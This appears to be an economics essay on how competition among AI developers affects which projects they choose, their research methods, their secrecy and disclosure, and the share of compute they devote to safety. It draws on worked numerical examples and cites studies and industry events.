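But the same restrictions may make a follower less willing to agree if they reduce its share of control after a contested race. The main case assumes that each country would get half. If the leader could expect 55 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement could last only until month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would fail after about three months.

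## What racing developers choose to invest in

Racing affects which projects developers choose as well as how fast they work. A lab with no rivals may do best with a slow project that brings a large reward, but a lab that expects a rival to succeed first may prefer a smaller project it can finish sooner.

Suppose a project succeeds at a rate of *k* a year and brings a prize of *P*. Rivals succeed at a combined rate of *m* a year, and their first success ends the opportunity. With a discount rate of *r*, and leaving out research costs, the project is worth

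*kP*/(*r* + *k* + *m*).

For example, a quick project might have a rate of 2 per year and a prize of 1, and a slow one a rate of 0.5 per year and a prize of 2.5. The quick project takes six months on average and the slow one two years. The table uses a discount rate of 10 percent.

| Rivals' success rate, *m* | Value of the quick project | Value of the slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 2.08 |
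| 1 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 1.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Without a rival, the slow project is worth more than twice as much as the quick one. The quick project becomes the better choice once *m* exceeds 1.9, or about one rival success every six months. When rivals are very fast, the choice depends almost entirely on *kP*, the expected prize per year of work, which is 2 for the quick project and 1.25 for the slow one.

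This result holds only if a rival's success spoils both projects. If rivals were all working on the quick project and their success left the slow project's prize intact, the slow project would still be worth 2.08, and rivalry would be a reason to choose it.

### Easy problems and crowded ones

One success often reduces the value of another project without destroying it. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives the example of a vaccine and a drug for the same disease. The vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first and the drug is worth 6 if it does, but each is worth half as much once the other exists. Developing both therefore yields 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the drug does.

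Suppose a firm working alone would need a little over three years on average to develop the vaccine and half as long to develop the drug. With a 10 percent discount rate, the formulas imply that a lone firm or two rivals would start with the vaccine. With three firms, each would gain by switching to the drug, although the total value would be higher if all three stayed with the vaccine. A firm that switches ignores how much its drug would reduce the value of its rivals' vaccine. It also has only a one-in-three chance of making the second invention, so being first with either product matters more to it.

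A more lucrative field attracts more firms, so higher rewards can speed up research while making the choice of projects worse. Bryan and colleagues estimated that 74 percent more firms would have worked on Covid-19 vaccines in the first half of 2020 under the best allocation of research. Most of this shortfall disappeared when they assumed that firms could collect the full social value of their inventions. By this estimate, the neglect of vaccines was due mostly to the difference between private and social value and partly to racing.

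Competition can also draw too many researchers to the most valuable problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, studied how a fixed number of researchers divide themselves among problems. For example, suppose two problems are worth 3 and 2. Each researcher has a 50 percent chance of solving the problem they choose, and if two work independently on the same problem, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one solves it. If the two researchers take different problems, the expected total value is 2.5. If both take the more valuable one, it is 2.25. But each expects about 1.13 from sharing the more valuable problem and 1 from working alone on the other, so both choose the more valuable one.

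The risk of losing a valuable problem to someone else makes the crowding worse. A planner would be in less of a hurry, because a problem that nobody solves this year is still there next year, but a researcher who waits will probably lose it. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that, even without this effect, the best allocation could be worth up to about 20 percent more than the competitive one.

Their result is consistent with the vaccine example, in which firms neglect the more valuable project. In both cases, firms crowd into the work with the highest expected return per unit of time, which may be high because the prize is large or because success is easy. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, likewise find that firms race toward easy projects of lower value, but also choose difficult ones when they can keep more of the value. They argue that patents and prizes may fail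 to correct these choices, because good policy would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't.

Firms may duplicate research for a more strategic reason. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms that choose between an established method and a new one that may not work at all. Suppose the established method succeeds once a year on average. If the new method works, it succeeds three times a year for the stronger firm and twice for the weaker one. The new method gives the weaker firm a higher immediate chance of success only while the probability that the method works is above 50 percent.

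Each failure makes both firms more pessimistic about the new method. If patents are strong, the weaker firm keeps trying it even after the probability that it works falls below 50 percent, because its failures will persuade the stronger firm to give up sooner. Equally able firms choose the same methods that a cartel would. On this account, duplication is a bigger problem between unequal rivals.

The argument assumes that each firm sees the other's failures, but AI labs publish few of theirs. Das and Klein also describe a model by the economists Akcigit and Liu in which a firm keeps quiet about a dead end because it benefits when its rival wastes effort on it.

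*Diversity and Technological Progress* gives a reason research may be too uniform even without duplication. Firms have little incentive to try alternatives because further innovations usually arrive before they can sell the alternatives profitably. A planner would choose more varied research, and the economy would grow faster. This seems relevant to AI, where a new kind of system that takes three years to develop must compete with the conventional models of three years from now. Researchers with unusual interests or skills partly correct the problem because they may pursue ideas that do not maximise profit.

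The cost of releasing a result can affect the size of the projects firms choose. In *Research Races* (Llambias and Murphy, 2026), high patent fees encourage firms to keep developing a large advance instead of splitting it into smaller ones. AI developers can release small improvements cheaply, which may encourage them to split their advances.

### How being ahead or behind affects the choice of method

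A follower that is far behind may do better with an unusual method that will probably fail. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) models a repeated race in which the standard method becomes more expensive as a follower falls further behind. A "crazy" method has a lower chance of success, but its cost does not depend on the gap. One success with either method puts the follower in the lead.

As a simplified example, suppose taking the lead is worth 100. The standard method has a 40 percent chance of success and costs 10 for each step the follower is behind. The unusual method has a 10 percent chance of success and always costs 5. When the follower is one step behind, the standard method has an expected profit of 30 and the unusual method 5. When the follower is four steps behind, the standard method only breaks even, while the unusual method still has an expected profit of 5, so the follower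 switches.

Andrews's real-world example is the discovery of a record-breaking superconductor in the 1980s by Bednorz and Müller, two IBM researchers in Zurich. Most scientists in the field expected success with organic compounds, but neither man was an expert in those. Catching up would have taken them a lot of effort, so an unpopular class of materials was a more reasonable choice for them than for the leaders.

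The unusual method also affects races before anyone uses it. If it becomes slightly cheaper, a distant follower works harder. But firms that are close together may work less hard, because falling far behind is less damaging and a large lead is less secure.

A follower may also choose a weaker method because the leader is using a better one. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with equal, fixed research budgets that choose between two methods. If they use the same method, both succeed or both fail and the gap stays the same, so the follower can catch up only by using the other one.

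Suppose one method has a 50 percent chance of moving a firm forward one step each period, and another has a 40 percent chance. If the leader uses the better method and the follower uses the worse one, the follower gains a step on the leader 20 percent of the time and loses one 30 percent of the time. The gap therefore grows by an average of a tenth of a step per period. A distant follower may accept this because it has more to gain from catching up than to lose from falling further behind.

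The leader would prefer to use the same method as the follower. Cabral compares this with a two-boat sailing race, in which the leading boat copies the other's moves to protect its lead. In equilibrium, both firms vary their choices, but the leader uses the better method more often and tends to pull away. It does not have to work harder than the follower to do so, and the efficiency effect does not contribute, because joint profits are the same however large the gap between the firms.

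Cabral proves this for methods that are almost equally promising, mostly when the leader is well ahead. If one method is much better, both firms use it. Cabral expects the leader's best strategy to be more complicated when it has several rivals, as AI developers do.

Copying weakens both of these arguments when they are applied to AI. A follower that can cheaply reproduce the leader's method has less reason to gamble on a different one. DeepSeek, for example, caught up with o1 by building the same kind of model. Unusual methods should be more attractive to newcomers that lack the computing power to follow the leaders.

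### Advances that are hard to copy

Copying also changes which advances are most worth making. Suppose one advance would earn $10 million a year until rivals copied it after six months, and another would earn $4 million a year but take two years to copy. At a 10 percent discount rate, the first is worth about $4.9 million and the second about $7.3 million. If nobody could copy either, they would be worth $100 million and $40 million.

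Bryan and colleagues cite a historical study by the economist Petra Moser that suggests inventors do respond this way. In countries without strong patent protection, inventors moved toward products they could protect by secrecy, such as Swiss watches.

An AI developer can also protect its profits by investing in things that rivals need alongside a good model, such as data centres, software and relationships with customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that firms with durable assets of this kind are better protected than firms that depend on the model itself. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted the model, and anyone who copied K3 would have faced the same shortage.

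Fast rivals can therefore push a lab toward projects it can finish quickly, while fast copying can push it toward advances that last, which may take longer to develop. The theory does not show which of these opposing effects is stronger for AI.

### Coding and AI research

AI developers make many similar choices, but that alone is weak evidence of racing, because firms with the same opportunities and customers would often choose alike anyway. A developer changing its plans because of a rival is stronger evidence. In December 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" and moved resources away from planned products after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. But one episode doesn't show how much of the industry's research follows this pattern.

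Programming is the clearest example of concentrated investment. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the American labour market. The benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of employment. Management made up 1.4 percent of the examples and legal work 0.3 percent, although 88 percent of management work and 70 percent of legal work is digital.

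Wang and colleagues think convenience is the main reason for this emphasis on programming. Programming tasks are easy to describe, and a computer can check the answers, which is much harder for a management decision. Programmers are also good customers. Racing could be another reason, since better programming helps a lab do AI research faster. The study counts benchmarks, many of which come from universities, so it only indirectly measures how AI companies spend their money.

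Anthropic invests heavily in automating research. By its own figures, AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. A firm without rivals would also want cheaper research, so this investment does not show that competition motivated it.

Researchers could distinguish racing from shared opportunity by looking at what a lab does after a rival makes progress. If Anthropic starts hiring more people for a type of work soon after OpenAI succeeds at it, while customer demand stays the same, racing is a likely cause. If both companies move toward the work as soon as it becomes technically possible, shared opportunity is more likely. Researchers could track hiring with the daily archive of both companies' job postings in Epoch AI's *Leading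 AI companies*, and use OpenRouter's sales by type of task as a rough measure of demand.

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's terms, whether too many labs work on coding depends on how much one more lab adds to progress there compared with what it would add elsewhere. Even clear evidence that labs respond to a rival would not prove that there are too many. Coding could be compared with a field where a computer can also check the answers but the commercial prize is smaller. If labs neglect such fields despite similar technical prospects, the ease of checking answers cannot fully explain why they choose coding.

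### Similar products and customers

American labs responded to DeepSeek's R1 partly by releasing open-weight models of their own, and to Kimi K3 by releasing products rapidly. These responses resemble those of the leader Cabral describes, which copies the follower's moves to protect its lead. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* also reports that use of open-weight models rose sharply in the eighteen months after R1, so the American labs may instead have been offering what customers wanted.

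AI companies' policies on military work have also become more alike. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to ban military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026, they gradually reversed these bans and began to seek defence partnerships, as xAI and Mistral already did.

A company might have dropped its ban because it feared losing contracts to rivals that had already dropped theirs, or because governments offered all the companies more money at about the same time. The order of events would help separate these explanations. If each company changed its policy soon after a rival won a contract, competition probably mattered. If they changed after a general increase in defence budgets, or after pressure from the same government, demand is the simpler explanation. Internal records would be better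 evidence than dates, because companies may respond to contracts they expect rivals to win.

### What developers publish

If copying makes secrecy more valuable, we would expect developers to publish less about their methods. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

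The fall probably overstates the change in behaviour, because the 2025 edition added new questions and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Scoring the same companies on the same questions in both years would give a fairer comparison.

Developers also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to rivals. Details of training data could expose them to copyright lawsuits, and some technical details could help criminals. If fear of copying were the main reason, companies would become most secretive about the information rivals could use. Their silence about training compute fits this, but they also disclose little information about their models' effects on society, which would be much less useful to a competitor. This suggests that other motives matter too.

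Secrecy also makes publications a poor guide to what labs are working on. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* estimated safety's share of research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by having an AI model classify their publications' titles. It warns that the companies' figures are not directly comparable, because a company blog post is not equivalent to a listed research paper.

Safety's share of a lab's publications can rise even if the lab's research does not change. Suppose a lab produces 20 safety papers and 80 others each year and publishes them all. If it starts withholding half of the others to keep them from rivals, safety's share of its publications rises from 20 to 33 percent. Racing could therefore make a lab look more committed to safety.

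### The share of resources for safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are split among more firms, they put more into speed and less into safety. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, presumably because letting a rival get there first would be worse. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

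Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research compute in the July week described above, half as much as AI-driven research. Others have proposed or promised much larger shares. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, over four years. Because the pledge did not cover compute acquired later, the promised amount would be at most 5 percent of the new total if OpenAI's compute quadrupled.

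A developer might spend a low share of its compute on safety research for reasons other than racing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer which delays a release for more testing can lose market share to less cautious rivals. But even a monopolist might spend too little because, as the report also notes, many of the harms from AI fall on people other than the developer and its customers. Safety research may also need skilled people more than it needs computing power, in which case a low share of compute would be weak evidence of a lab's priorities.

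These explanations predict different patterns of safety spending. If racing is the cause, a lab would spend less on safety when a rival gets closer, and more when its rivals credibly agree to do the same. If the cause is harm to outsiders, the share spent on safety would be low whether or not rivals are close, and it would rise if courts or new laws made developers pay for the harm. If the cause is a shortage of skilled researchers, more money or compute would have little effect until labs could hire more of them.

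When Anthropic published its figures, it said it would expect them to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development. This is a small piece of evidence for the first explanation, but it carries less weight than an observed change would, because it is an expectation from a company that favours such coordination.

Competition did not stop OpenAI from taking some precautions that delayed training and used more compute, even when it was almost level with Anthropic. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026 and introduced monitoring that uses about 20 percent more compute. If this overhead applied to all of OpenAI's capability research, a fixed supply of compute would do about 17 percent less work, and research would be about 9 percent slower under Gan's assumption that research speed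 rises with the square root of compute. The 20 percent is not comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent, because monitoring today's models is different from research on how to make future ones safe.

A lab could also do more safety research without slowing its capability research by using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. Gan modelled this for a single lab with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed. If the lab cut the services customers receive over the 18 months of rapid development by 11.5 percent, and did more of the extra safety work early, the risk would fall to 51 percent. Early work helps more because what the lab learns reduces all later dangers. In a version that starts with a 25 percent risk, the same policy reduces it to 14 percent.

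This might appeal to a racing developer because its models would still reach each level of capability on the same date. But Gan's model has only one lab, so customers have nowhere else to go. In a real race, they might switch to a rival, leaving the lab with less revenue to spend on future research. The least damaging source of safety compute therefore depends partly on whether a developer is more afraid of losing customers or its technical lead.

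Better records of how labs use their computing power would make these explanations easier to test. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the computing time and purpose of every workload. They warn that a basic version would be vulnerable to cheating, but think additional checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. That might be accurate enough to detect a large shift away from capability research, but not a small change in the share of computing power used for safety. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as safety research, since work that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable.
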